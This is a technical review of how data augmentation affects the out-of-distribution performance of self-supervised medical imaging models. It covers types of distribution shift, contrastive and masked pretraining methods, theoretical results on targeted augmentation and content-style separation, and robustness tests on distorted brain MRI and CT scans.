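# Data augmentation and the out-of-distribution gap of self-supervised medical imaging models

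## The gap, pretraining without labels, and what augmentation does

Medical imaging models are neural networks that analyse X-rays, scans or microscope slides, for instance to estimate whether a disease is present or to trace the outline of a tumour. They often perform worse at a hospital that supplied none of their training images. This drop in performance is the out-of-distribution (OOD) gap, and the systematic difference between the two sets of images is called distribution shift. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as cropped, recoloured or noisy ones. It is an easy way to try to reduce the gap because it needs no images from the new hospital. The core of a self-supervised model is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation). The encoder first trains on images with no diagnoses attached, and in several common methods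 the alterations largely determine what it learns at that stage.

### How hospitals differ

Suppose a model is trained to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from only one hospital. To make the slides, a technician cuts each node into thin slices, stains them with two dyes and scans them digitally. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A second hospital leaves its slides in the dye for less time, so the tissue looks paler. It also cuts thicker slices, and its scanner produces a warmer tint and a different resolution. Its patients are older, and more of its nodes contain tumour because it is a referral centre for advanced cancer. These differences occur together but call for different remedies.

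Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, provide terms for distinguishing them. Z is the patient's real anatomy, X is the image and Y is the diagnosis. Acquisition shift is a change in how anatomy becomes an image, P(X|Z), and covers the dye, the scanner and the slice thickness. Population shift is a change in the anatomy itself, P(Z), as with the older patients. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y). Their example, which combines acquisition and population shift, is a brain-tumour model that a team develops on a 3-tesla research scanner with mostly older patients and then uses on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. In radiology, acquisition shift can alter resolution, contrast, patient positioning and the markings on an image, according to *RadEdit* (2023). Castro and colleagues also describe annotation shift, where two hospitals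 would label the same image differently, a problem that altering the images cannot fix.

Other authors categorize these shifts differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups devices, protocols and populations under "conditional shift", while Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, call scanner and demographic changes "covariate shift". Separating these changes from prevalence shifts matters more than what they are called, because detection and correction work differently for each. Roschewitz and colleagues tried to detect scanner changes in sets of 250 mammography exams. Comparing a supervised classifier's outputs with its outputs on reference exams detected only 25% of the changes, while comparing image representations detected at least 80%, unless the encoder was untrained.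 For prevalence shifts, comparing classifier outputs worked better. Recalibrating a model's outputs can correct for a prevalence shift, but may badly damage calibration when the real cause is a scanner change.

Augmentation likewise helps with some shifts and not others. It can imitate acquisition shift quite directly, but it can imitate population shift only to the extent that bending or resizing an image resembles real anatomical variation. It doesn't address prevalence shift because, as Castro and colleagues point out, altering an image while keeping its label adds no information about the label distribution, P(Y).

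### Pretraining without labels

Labelling images takes specialists' time, whereas unlabelled images are often plentiful. Self-supervised pretraining uses unlabelled images to train an encoder on a task built from the images themselves, called the pretraining objective. Researchers then judge the encoder in one of two ways. A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a simple classifier on its output, so the score reflects the information that pretraining made easy to extract from that output. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder, usually on labelled images for one task.

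The contrastive method SimCLR comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each by cropping, colour distortion and blur. The encoder processes all 2N views, and a small extra network converts each representation into a vector z. For a matching pair of views i and j, the loss is

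loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every view k except i itself, and the temperature τ sets how heavily close matches count. The loss falls as the two views of one image move closer together and farther from the other 2(N − 1) views. After pretraining, the extra network is discarded and only the encoder is kept.

Those other views, the negatives, stop the encoder from collapsing, which means giving the same output for every image. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that a network can avoid collapse without negatives. Its method, SimSiam, passes two views of an image through the same encoder, and a small predictor on one side learns to predict the other side's output. Training sends no corrections back through that other side, an operation called stop-gradient. The two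 sides then swap roles. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe reached 67.7% accuracy. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the outputs collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

DINO, the self-distillation method introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains a student network to match a teacher network of the same design. It cuts two large "global" crops and several small "local" ones from each image. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the global ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's and are not trained directly. DINO prevents collapse by centring the teacher's output, which keeps any single dimension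 from dominating, and sharpening it, which keeps the output from becoming uniform.

Masked reconstruction works without matching views. The masked autoencoder in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cuts an image into square patches, hides a random 75% of them and gives the encoder only the rest. A second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. Researchers discard the decoder after pretraining. The results for such encoders depend a good deal on the test. When He and colleagues deepened the decoder from one block to eight, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%.

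### When augmentation sets the task

In SimCLR, SimSiam and DINO, augmentation defines the task that the encoder has to solve. Two unaltered copies of an image match trivially, but when the copies differ, the encoder has to use features that the alterations preserve and has little reason to keep those they scramble. Chen and colleagues point out that if cropping is the only alteration, two crops of one photograph still share nearly the same distribution of colours. That is enough to tell images apart, so a network may solve the task without recognising any object. Colour distortion removes this shortcut. The same problem arises with tissue slides, because two crops from one slide share its stain, which also reveals something about the hospital.

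In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO on ImageNet with only two global crops, and a linear probe reached 72.6% accuracy. When they replaced the displaced crops with four recoloured versions of a single crop, accuracy was 38.5%. In this experiment, the displacement between views accounted for most of the training task's usefulness.

In supervised training, by contrast, the label defines the task and augmentation adds more examples of it. Van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction for medical images in *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays*, and Chen and colleagues measured its effect on photographs. When they raised colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, SimCLR's probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from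 77.0% to 75.7%. An augmentation recipe's success in supervised training is therefore weak evidence that it will work in pretraining, and vice versa.

Masked reconstruction resembles the supervised case, since the mask already makes the task hard. He and colleagues obtained 84.0% after fine-tuning with no augmentation, 84.9% with random crops, and 84.3% with crops and colour changes. Crops made a larger difference to the linear probe, raising it from 65.7% to 73.5%, so they are still worth using. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) helps explain why. It compares models trained with one fixed mask per image to models given a fresh mask each time. Fresh masks gave better encoders when images were not cropped or flipped, but cropping and flipping removed most of that advantage in the vision-transformer experiments, mainly by improving the fixed-mask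 models. A new crop puts different content under the same mask, so it provides some of the same variety as a fresh mask.

In their simplified linear model, masked prediction rewards the encoder for capturing whatever correlates across different parts of an image. This implies that the encoder will learn stain tint and scanner contrast, which can differ between hospitals, because they help to predict hidden pixels. Recolouring the whole image before masking does not change this, because the hidden patches have the new colour too and the encoder still has to represent it.

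*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) qualifies the claim that augmentation defines the task. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues trained DINOv2, a successor of DINO that adds masked prediction, with the same colour changes applied to all views of an image. This adds variety without pushing the encoder to ignore colour. Given enough data, this version also passed 80% on ImageNet, although the full recipe still scored higher. Even a version using only masking and crops without rescaling reached 84.0% after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k. They conclude that the variety matters more than training the encoder to ignore colour. However, cropping still defined the matching task in every version, and the result depended on large, diverse data, which many medical collections lack.

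### Families of augmentation

The alterations in use fall into eight broad families.

| Family | What it does to a training image | Hospital difference it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Flips, rotates, shifts, crops or bends it | Patient positioning, field of view |
| Intensity and colour | Changes brightness, contrast or hue | Exposure, scanner calibration |
| Noise and blur | Adds random speckle or softens edges | Low dose, poor focus, low resolution |
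| Simulated scanner artefacts | Adds traces of patient movement, faint repeated outlines, stripes or uneven brightness | Faults and settings of MRI machines |
| Image mixing | Blends two images, or pastes part of one into another | None directly |
| Frequency-domain | Changes the strength of coarse and fine patterns | Overall contrast and texture |
| Style or stain | Borrows another image's look, or varies the strength of each tissue dye | Staining recipe, slide scanner |
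| Fully synthetic | Builds a new image from a map of the anatomy | Contrasts and scanners absent from the data |

Frequency-domain methods use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The waves' strengths (amplitudes) carry much of the overall contrast and texture, and their positions (phases) carry much of the layout of edges. Swapping amplitudes between two scans can therefore change how a scan looks while leaving the anatomy roughly in place.

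Fully synthetic training moves furthest from the original data. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a procedure in which a program takes a map that marks each brain structure, deforms it at random, gives every structure a random shade of grey and then adds artefacts. Each training step uses a new image, and the images deliberately vary more than those from any real scanner would. The method needs anatomical maps, so Hoffmann presents it chiefly for supervised tasks such as outlining structures.

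Generic augmentation, such as random flips or RandAugment (which applies a random selection from a fixed menu), is not tailored to the differences between hospitals. Targeted augmentation randomises a particular hospital-dependent feature and leaves the medically useful ones intact. Stain colour jitter attempts this by randomly varying the strength of the two dyes. Any alteration can also damage medically useful features. In masked pretraining on chest X-rays, *Delving into Masked Autoencoders for Multi-Label Thorax Disease Classification* (2022) reports that cropping helped consistently, but that the average disease-detection score was 1.0% higher with crops that kept at least half of the image than with crops that could shrink to a fifth. The suggested reason is that tight crops can cut out the lesion. When the task is to outline a structure, any augmentation that moves the image must move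 the outline too, or the training label becomes wrong.

### Measuring the gap

Studies in this area often report two scores, AUROC and Dice. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the disease's prevalence changes but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, AUROC stays the same apart from chance variation, though the model's predicted probabilities may now be wrong. The Dice score measures how much two outlined regions overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a model marks 100 pixels, an expert marks 80 and they share 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.80.

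The simplest measure of the OOD gap is the drop, which is a model's score on familiar data minus its score on unfamiliar data. The drop can mislead because it doesn't show whether either score improved. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.88 at its home hospital and 0.80 at a new one, and augmentation raises these to 0.94 and 0.86. The model is clearly better for patients at the new hospital, but the drop is still 0.08. If augmentation had instead lowered the home score to 0.82 and left the new one at 0.80, the drop would have shrunk to 0.02 even though the model improved at neither hospital.

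The share of the gap closed avoids this by comparing the improvement with what was achievable at the new hospital. The reference is the same kind of model trained with that hospital's own data and tested on other patients there. With invented numbers, if augmentation raises the score at the new hospital from 0.80 to 0.86 and the reference scores 0.90, the share is (0.86 − 0.80)/(0.90 − 0.80), or 60%. Using this reference also accounts for a hospital whose cases are harder. However, it requires labelled data from the new site, and the ratio becomes unstable when the reference barely beats the starting model. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, made this type of comparison when testing REMEDIS, a method that applies SimCLR to medical images. They measured each model at new clinical sites without retraining, then retrained it on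 growing fractions of the new data and compared it with supervised models trained on all of it. Many studies report only the two raw scores, which are enough to calculate the drop but not the share.

In 2021, Fedorov, Geenjaar and colleagues reported in *Tasting the Cake* that self-supervised models of brain scans were less robust than expected, and that "extensive augmentation" could counter the weakness. The question here is how much of the OOD gap augmentation closes at real hospitals for models pretrained without labels, and which alterations close it. A higher score would not show whether the encoder has stopped relying on shortcuts (cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general) or still carries them in a form the test did not expose. Much of the strongest evidence comes from supervised models, where augmentation serves a different purpose, so the interpretation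 of each result depends on the type of training.

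## Theory: when augmentation can help at unseen hospitals

Whether an augmentation helps at a new hospital depends largely on which image features it randomises. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) worked this out mathematically in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. Their results suggest why flips may do little about differences between hospitals, and why randomising all of those differences can be worse than no augmentation. The analysis covers supervised models, so pretraining without labels needs a separate theory.

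### Four kinds of image feature

Gao and colleagues classify features by whether their distribution varies between hospitals and whether they help predict the label across the whole population of hospitals. Their medical example is Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides used for detecting tumour tissue, with training images from three hospitals.

| | Similar at every hospital | Varies between hospitals |
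|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the label everywhere** | x_obj: tumour features common to all hospitals | x_d:robust: tumour features linked to cancer stage |
| **Does not predict the label in general** | x_noise: orientation of the tissue | x_d:spu: stain colour |

The top right cell is unusual because its features differ by hospital but are still useful for diagnosis. At two of the three training hospitals, most patients have earlier-stage cancer (pN1), while nearly half of those at the third have a later stage (pN2). Stage correlates with how the tumour looks, so tumour appearance also differs by hospital. Stain colour is spurious because it doesn't generally predict tumours across hospitals. But in the three training hospitals, tumour and healthy patches happen to differ in average colour, and a model trained on them can exploit that difference.

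A generic augmentation randomizes x_noise, as a flip does with orientation. A targeted augmentation randomizes only x_d:spu. A domain-invariant augmentation randomizes both x_d:spu and x_d:robust, so the image no longer depends on the hospital.

### Why more images do not replace more hospitals

The theorems concern linear regression. Each hospital has a hidden list of attributes μ, one for each hospital-dependent feature, and every attribute comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². An image shows its hospital's attributes with added noise of variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² therefore measures how much hospitals differ from one another compared with images from the same hospital. The label is a number:

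y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise

The β terms are weights, and the spurious attributes do not appear in the equation. There are D training hospitals and p_dom hospital-dependent features, of which p_robust are robust and p_spu are spurious. Excess risk is a model's expected squared error at hospitals in general minus that of the best possible linear model. All the theorems assume unlimited images from each training hospital.

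Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation. If D is smaller than p_dom, then

excess risk ≥ τ²‖β_robust‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) · (1 − D/p_dom)

The quantity τ²‖β_robust‖² is the part of the label's variance that comes from differences between hospitals. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound because it leaves the fitted weights unchanged with unlimited images.

Extra images from the same hospitals don't help because D hospitals provide only D lists of attributes. The fitted weights on the hospital-dependent features must be a combination of those lists, and each list mixes robust attributes with spurious ones. Suppose the hospital with the palest stain also has the most advanced cancers. Paleness then predicts advanced cancer in the training data, and more slides from that hospital would only make the estimate of this correlation more precise. Adding a hospital with a different pairing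 of stain and stage would weaken the correlation.

Targeted augmentation breaks the coincidence artificially. It drives the weights on the spurious features to zero, which leaves only p_robust features to learn from the D hospitals. Theorem 2 assumes γ² > 1 and lets r be any number between 0 and 1. If

D > 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4·D·p_robust) / (1 − r)²

then

excess risk ≤ τ²‖β_robust‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) · [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4·D·p_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

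The constant r has no physical meaning. A larger r gives a tighter bound but requires more hospitals. The bound falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D and no longer depends on the number of spurious features.

With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess risk is exactly τ²‖β_robust‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) for any number of hospitals (Theorem 4), because the model loses the robust features along with the spurious ones and adding hospitals does not recover them.

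Gao and colleagues' simulation settings, γ² = 10 with 5 robust and 500 spurious features, illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose there are 200 training hospitals and r = 0.2. The shared factor γ²/(1 + γ²) is 10/11, or 0.909, in units of τ²‖β_robust‖².

- **No augmentation, or generic augmentation:** the excess risk is at least 0.909 × (1 − 200/505) = 0.549.
- **Targeted augmentation:** log(4 × 200 × 5) is 8.294, so the theorem requires more than 2 × 7 × 8.294/0.64 = 181.4 hospitals, and 200 is enough. The excess risk is at most 0.909 × [1/200 + 116.1/(200 × 9)] = 0.063.
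- **Domain-invariant augmentation:** the excess risk is 0.909.

Even the best linear model has an error of 1/(1 + γ²), or 0.091, in these units because it has only noisy measurements of the attributes. Training without augmentation adds at least six times this much error, while targeted augmentation adds less than this much.

In the simulations with 100,000 images in total, generic augmentation gave no improvement over unaugmented training. With 5,000 images, it lowered the error because unaugmented models memorised individual images by their x_noise features. It still did much worse than targeted augmentation when there were fewer than 1,000 hospitals. Many medical datasets are small, so flips and rotations may improve results at a new hospital by reducing memorisation, without making the model less dependent on the stain or the scanner.

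### How far the linear result carries over

Most medical studies have far fewer than two hundred training hospitals. Even with a single robust feature and r close to zero, Theorem 2 requires 29 hospitals, and Camelyon17 has three for training. With so few hospitals, the argument behind Theorem 1 also applies to the robust features. For three hospitals and five robust features, the excess risk is at least 0.909 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.36 with perfect targeted augmentation, compared with at least 0.90 without augmentation. The theory therefore allows a large benefit with three hospitals but doesn't guarantee one. Gao and colleagues measured a large improvement on Camelyon17 from stain colour jitter.

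The theory also assumes that the training hospitals and the new ones are random draws from one population. This may not hold if a team trains a model at university hospitals and then uses it in rural clinics. The excess risk is also an average over hospitals, so it can be low even if the model fails seriously at one of them.

The most demanding assumption is that the designer knows which features are spurious and can randomise only those. Suppose an augmentation in the example above randomises only half of the 500 spurious features. The model then has 255 hospital-dependent features left and 200 hospitals. By Theorem 1, its excess risk is at least 0.20, over three times the upper bound for an augmentation that randomises all 500. An augmentation that also damages robust features moves towards the domain-invariant case.

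It isn't always obvious which features belong in which group. If all hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, the look of a portable image predicts disease at every hospital and so counts as robust under this definition, although it is not a sign of disease in the body.

A second supervised theory, from *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023), is stricter about which features are useful. It divides the contents of an image into causal factors, which determine the label, and non-causal ones. The paper proves that a model is optimal at a new site if it minimises the training loss, gives the same prediction for any two images with the same causal factors, and has training data that include every causal factor present at the new site. Augmentation can help with the second condition but does little for the third, because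 recolouring slides does not create a tumour type absent from the training hospitals.

This theory would discard the portable-machine cue that Gao and colleagues' definition keeps. They differ because they make different assumptions about what an image reveals. The causal model assumes that the image shows the causal factors completely, so other cues add nothing. Gao and colleagues assume that the useful attributes are visible only through noise, so a cue from the setting can improve the average prediction. Medical images are often ambiguous, which favours the second assumption for average accuracy, but the cue would become misleading if a hospital changed how it uses its portable machines.

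Neither theory describes pretraining, because pretraining doesn't fit weights to labels. But the problem Gao and colleagues describe can arise afterwards, when someone fits a linear probe to labelled images from only a few hospitals. How much it harms the probe's performance depends on which hospital-dependent features remain after pretraining.

### Separating content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied which features survive. They treat an image as x = f(c, s), where f turns hidden variables into pixels. The content c is everything that the augmentation never changes, and the style s is everything that it may change. These are the only meanings of the two words here, so "content" can include medically useless details and "style" can include signs of disease. Style may also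 depend on content, as when a certain kind of tissue takes up more dye.

Their main theorem for contrastive learning concerns an encoder g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for an image x and its altered copy x̃. The second, H, is the entropy of the outputs, which measures how spread out they are and prevents collapse. The theorem states that the resulting output is a reversible function of c, so it contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else. This is because an output that varied with style would differ between the two copies and raise the first term, while discarding any content would make the outputs less spread out than they could be. SimCLR's loss approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave the connection to SimSiam open, and the theorem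 does not cover masked reconstruction.

Contrastive pretraining therefore removes hospital signatures (information that reveals where an image was made) only if the augmentations vary them. The ideal encoder ignores staining if random changes in dye strength make it a style variable. But if no augmentation alters slice thickness or the scanner's resolution, these are content, and the encoder must retain them in full.

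Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-rendered images of seven kinds of object with known position, rotation and lighting. They pretrained an encoder with SimCLR's loss and different augmentations, then tried to predict each property from its output. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Augmentation | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
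| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder captured the background colour perfectly but predicted the object's class no better than guessing among seven classes. A shared stain on tissue slides is the same kind of shortcut. According to the theorem, the encoder should also have kept the object's class, which counts as content because cropping never changes it. The encoder can still favour the easier cue because the theorem describes only a perfect optimum with unlimited data.

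Medical images only partly meet the other assumptions. The function f has to be reversible, so that an image determines its hidden variables, but a chest X-ray flattens a three-dimensional body, so different anatomies can look almost the same. The variables have to be continuous and occur in every combination, but scanner models are discrete and a hospital may own only one. Each style variable also has to vary through a full range of nearby values, whatever the values of the others. Image operations don't vary the variables this independently. In the rendered images, rotating the picture changed the object's position as well as its rotation.

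The theorem also applies only when the encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content variables. When von Kügelgen and colleagues allowed more outputs in a simulation, the extra capacity encoded style. Encoders for medical images commonly output hundreds of numbers or more, so some staining information could remain even after training with stain jitter. The output can also predict style when style depends on content. In a simulation of this case, it did so with an R² of 0.80 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.07 when the two were independent. Similarly, if a hospital treats mostly advanced cancers, its identity may be partly predictable from the tumours themselves.

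The separation becomes harmful when the feature that varies is a sign of disease. CT brightness measures tissue density on a fixed scale, and emphysema appears as abnormally low density in the lungs. Random shifts in overall brightness turn absolute density into style, although the contrast between a diseased area and its healthy surroundings may survive. Random resizing similarly turns the absolute size of an enlarged heart into style, but not its width relative to the chest. The theorem cannot be used to choose a safe augmentation strength, because in the ideal case even slight random variation removes a variable completely. In real training, strength matters, as the SimCLR experiments with colour distortion showed.

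This choice is harder when one encoder has to serve many tasks. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* notes that an altered copy often preserves the information for one class but not for others. A brightness change, for example, might leave a rib fracture clear while hiding a faint lung abnormality. Von Kügelgen and colleagues single out medical imaging as a field where users should remember that the choice of augmentation decides what counts as content.

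### Linking hospitals through augmented views

An encoder can also keep the hospital signature and still work at another hospital. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pretraining on unlabelled images from two domains, followed by training a classifier on labels from only one. They explain transfer between the domains with a graph in which each image is a node. The strength of the link between two images is the probability that augmentation produces both from the same original.

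Their smallest example has four nodes, which in hospital terms could be tumour and healthy tissue at hospitals A and B. Four numbers describe the links:

| Link strength | Diagnosis | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Same | Same |
| α | Same | Different |
| β | Different | Same |
| γ | Different | Different |

The condition is that ρ is larger than both α and β, which are both larger than γ. This means augmentation should be less likely to make an image resemble one that differs in both diagnosis and hospital than one that differs in only one of them.

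The four-node case shows why this works. The graph has four basic patterns, and an encoder with three output numbers keeps the three strongest:

- constant, the same for every image: ρ + α + β + γ
- hospital, separating A from B: ρ + β − α − γ
- diagnosis, separating tumour from healthy tissue: ρ + α − β − γ
- mixed, grouping tumours at A with healthy tissue at B: ρ + γ − α − β

The diagnosis pattern is stronger than the mixed one exactly when α > γ, and the hospital pattern is stronger exactly when β > γ. If both hold, the encoder drops the mixed pattern and represents hospital and diagnosis along separate directions. A classifier trained only at hospital A then uses the diagnosis direction, because the hospital direction doesn't vary there, and it is correct at B. If α < γ < β, the encoder drops the diagnosis pattern and keeps the mixed one, so a classifier trained only at A gets every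 image at B wrong.

Shen and colleagues extend the result to many classes and domains with a random graph. They also prove that a simple classifier can still identify the domain from the encoder's output, so in this theory an encoder can transfer well without removing the hospital signature. *Beyond Separability* (2022) proves transfer with a modified classifier under a weaker condition, essentially only α > γ.

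The experiments, which used everyday images, support the theory reasonably well. On 12 pairs of domains from DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs and sketches, a formula using only α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in relative accuracy on the new domain. The ratio α/γ had much more influence than β/γ. The directions for class and domain were almost perpendicular, as predicted. But the directions that separated the same class in the two domains had an average similarity of only 0.19, where 1 would mean identical, so the separation in real encoders is much rougher than in the theory. Training that tried to erase the domain did about as well with the same augmentations (45.8% accuracy against 44.9%).

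The one direct check on medical images is in Qu and Xie (2024). *Connect Later* estimated the links for Camelyon17 from how often a classifier confused augmented patches from different groups, and found α = 0.160, β = 0.198 and γ = 0.152. The condition holds, but α exceeds γ by only 0.008.

The condition is most likely to fail when one image property depends on both the hospital and the disease. Suppose scanner B produces darker lung images than scanner A, and emphysema also makes lungs look darker. Randomly darkening an image of a healthy lung from A can then make it look like a healthy lung from B, which raises α, or like a diseased one from B, which raises γ. Stronger augmentation helps only if it raises α more than γ. Stain jitter is more promising where tumour and healthy tissue differ mainly in the shape and arrangement of cells, because changing the colour then makes images from different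 hospitals look alike without making tumour look like healthy tissue.

Unequal disease prevalence is another difficulty, because the main theorem assumes equal numbers of images for every combination of class and domain, and labels from a single domain. If the labels come from two hospitals and one has many more tumours, the hospital direction predicts the diagnosis in the training data. A classifier may therefore learn to use that direction, even though the encoder represents hospital and diagnosis separately.

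The theory also assumes that unlabelled images from the second hospital were available during pretraining. This is realistic when a hospital can share its scans but has no time to label them. A hospital that contributed no images has no nodes in the graph, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Pretraining on many hospitals could still help if the new one resembles some of them, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

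## Tests on artificially distorted images

Researchers can imitate acquisition shift by deliberately distorting test images. They train a model on ordinary scans, add increasing amounts of noise, blur or another distortion to a labelled test set, and record the score at each level. The original and distorted sets contain the same scans of the same patients, so a fall in the score must come from the distortion. Comparing scores between two real hospitals can't isolate the effect of the scanners, because the patients differ too.

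### How to imitate a bad scan

The most convincing distortions copy the physics of the scanner. An MRI machine records an image as a collection of waves, called k-space, and a Fourier transform converts them into a picture. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, altered k-space to imitate several faults. Weakening every third line produces faint, displaced copies of the head (ghosting). Cutting off the outer part produces ripples beside sharp edges (Gibbs ringing). Adding two abnormally strong points (spikes) produces stripes across the whole picture. They imitated a bias field, a smooth unevenness in brightness, by multiplying the image by a factor that is 1 at the centre and falls towards the corners. The ghosting is approximate because it doesn't model head movement during the scan.

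The amount of distortion is harder to justify than the type. Mielcarz and colleagues chose five levels by eye, stopping while the anatomy was still recognisable. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, chose levels intended to keep validation performance above 0.49. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) calibrates its five levels with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, which makes different distortions easier to compare. None of these scales measures how often hospitals produce scans that distorted.

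### Brain scans and "extensive augmentation"

Fedorov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on self-supervised models, using two types of brain scan from the OASIS-3 dataset. T1 scans show anatomy, and fALFF maps, calculated from functional MRI, show how much of the signal at each point consists of slow fluctuations. The main group was 826 non-Hispanic Caucasian subjects, about 70% of them healthy and 15% with Alzheimer's disease. After pretraining, the team froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on its 64 output numbers to separate the Alzheimer's patients from the healthy subjects.

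SimCLR matches two altered copies of one image, but three of the objectives here matched a subject's T1 scan with their fALFF map. All the models were trained with random flips and crops.

| Objective | What the encoder learned to do |
|---|---|
| Supervised | Predict the diagnosis from one type of scan |
| AE | Compress one type of scan and rebuild it |
| S | Give a subject's T1 and fALFF scans similar representations |
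| S–AE | Do both of the previous tasks |
| CL–CS | Match features at individual locations in one type of scan with local and overall features of the other |

The test distortions included rotation, scaling, bending, motion, ghosting, spikes, blur, bias field, noise and contrast changes. Some were extreme, with rotations of up to 90 degrees and enlargements of up to 2.5 times.

On T1 scans, the supervised model outperformed the self-supervised ones in most tests, although it could break down under strong ghosting, spikes, blur or noise. CL–CS did much worse than the others under the same distortions. S–AE did much better than either S or AE alone. On fALFF maps, S–AE and CL–CS beat the supervised model in most tests, and S failed completely. The fALFF results are harder to apply to hospitals because, as Fedorov and colleagues point out, most of these distortions don't occur naturally in such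 heavily processed maps.

The abstract's claim about "extensive augmentation" rests on a narrow experiment. Fedorov and colleagues took one objective, CL–CS, and added random noise to its pretraining images with a probability of 0.33 and a maximum standard deviation of 1.0. The noise was strong, but it was the only alteration they added. It partly improved robustness on T1, may have reduced it for some distortions, and did not help on fALFF. They say the approach needs further tuning. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim, that adding noise during pretraining can make CL–CS somewhat less sensitive to distortions in T1 images.

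Dropout was more effective on T1. It randomly switches off some of a network's internal features during training, here with a probability of 0.5, and does not alter the images. It gave the supervised model a significant advantage over the self-supervised models on T1, but it also failed on fALFF. The paper reports neither dropout for CL–CS nor added noise for the supervised model, so it does not compare the two remedies on the same kind of model.

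A model can also score well on distorted images by relying on a crude marker of disease. Enlarging the scans by 1.7 times or more left only the centre of the brain visible. The supervised model and CL–CS may have coped by relying on the size of the fluid-filled ventricles there, a well-known but crude marker of Alzheimer's disease. The other models seemed to use the whole brain, and their performance fell more. With dropout, the supervised model no longer relied only on the centre. Fedorov and colleagues question whether robustness to such scaling is desirable.

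A separate test used undistorted scans from 134 African American subjects, 34 of them with Alzheimer's disease. Fedorov and colleagues saw no evident racial trend when they compared these results with those for held-out Caucasian subjects. S scored only 0.5 on fALFF, probably because its representations had collapsed in pretraining. The test could easily have missed a moderate gap, because an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 34 patients and 100 healthy subjects has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 by a standard approximation. All the subjects also came from the same dataset, so the test examined the effect of a different population, not of a new hospital's scanner.

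### A robustness gain that clean scores hid

Navarro and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about self-supervision in the same year. They cut images into pieces, shuffled the pieces and trained a network to work out the correct arrangement. They then fine-tuned it to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays or to outline 20 organs and other structures on CT, and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on the labelled images.

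On clean images, pretraining made little difference. Accuracy for pneumonia was 0.761 with pretraining and 0.739 without, and the Dice score for CT was 0.910 with it and 0.900 without. Navarro and colleagues then applied seven distortions at five levels each: blur, lower resolution, changes in brightness and contrast, and three kinds of noise. The pretrained X-ray model had higher average accuracy under all seven. The difference was clearest (p < 0.001) for brightness, blur and resolution. On CT, the pretrained model did better under every distortion except impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values and reduced both models to a Dice score of about 0.1.

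Pretraining made the largest difference on real images from another source. On KiTS2019, a separate set of kidney scans, the CT models had a Dice score of 0.670 with pretraining and 0.486 without it. This advantage of 0.184 is far larger than the 0.010 on familiar scans. Subtracting these scores from the earlier ones would not measure the OOD gap, however, because the earlier scores average over 20 structures and these cover only kidneys.

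The designs of the two studies differ enough that both results can hold.

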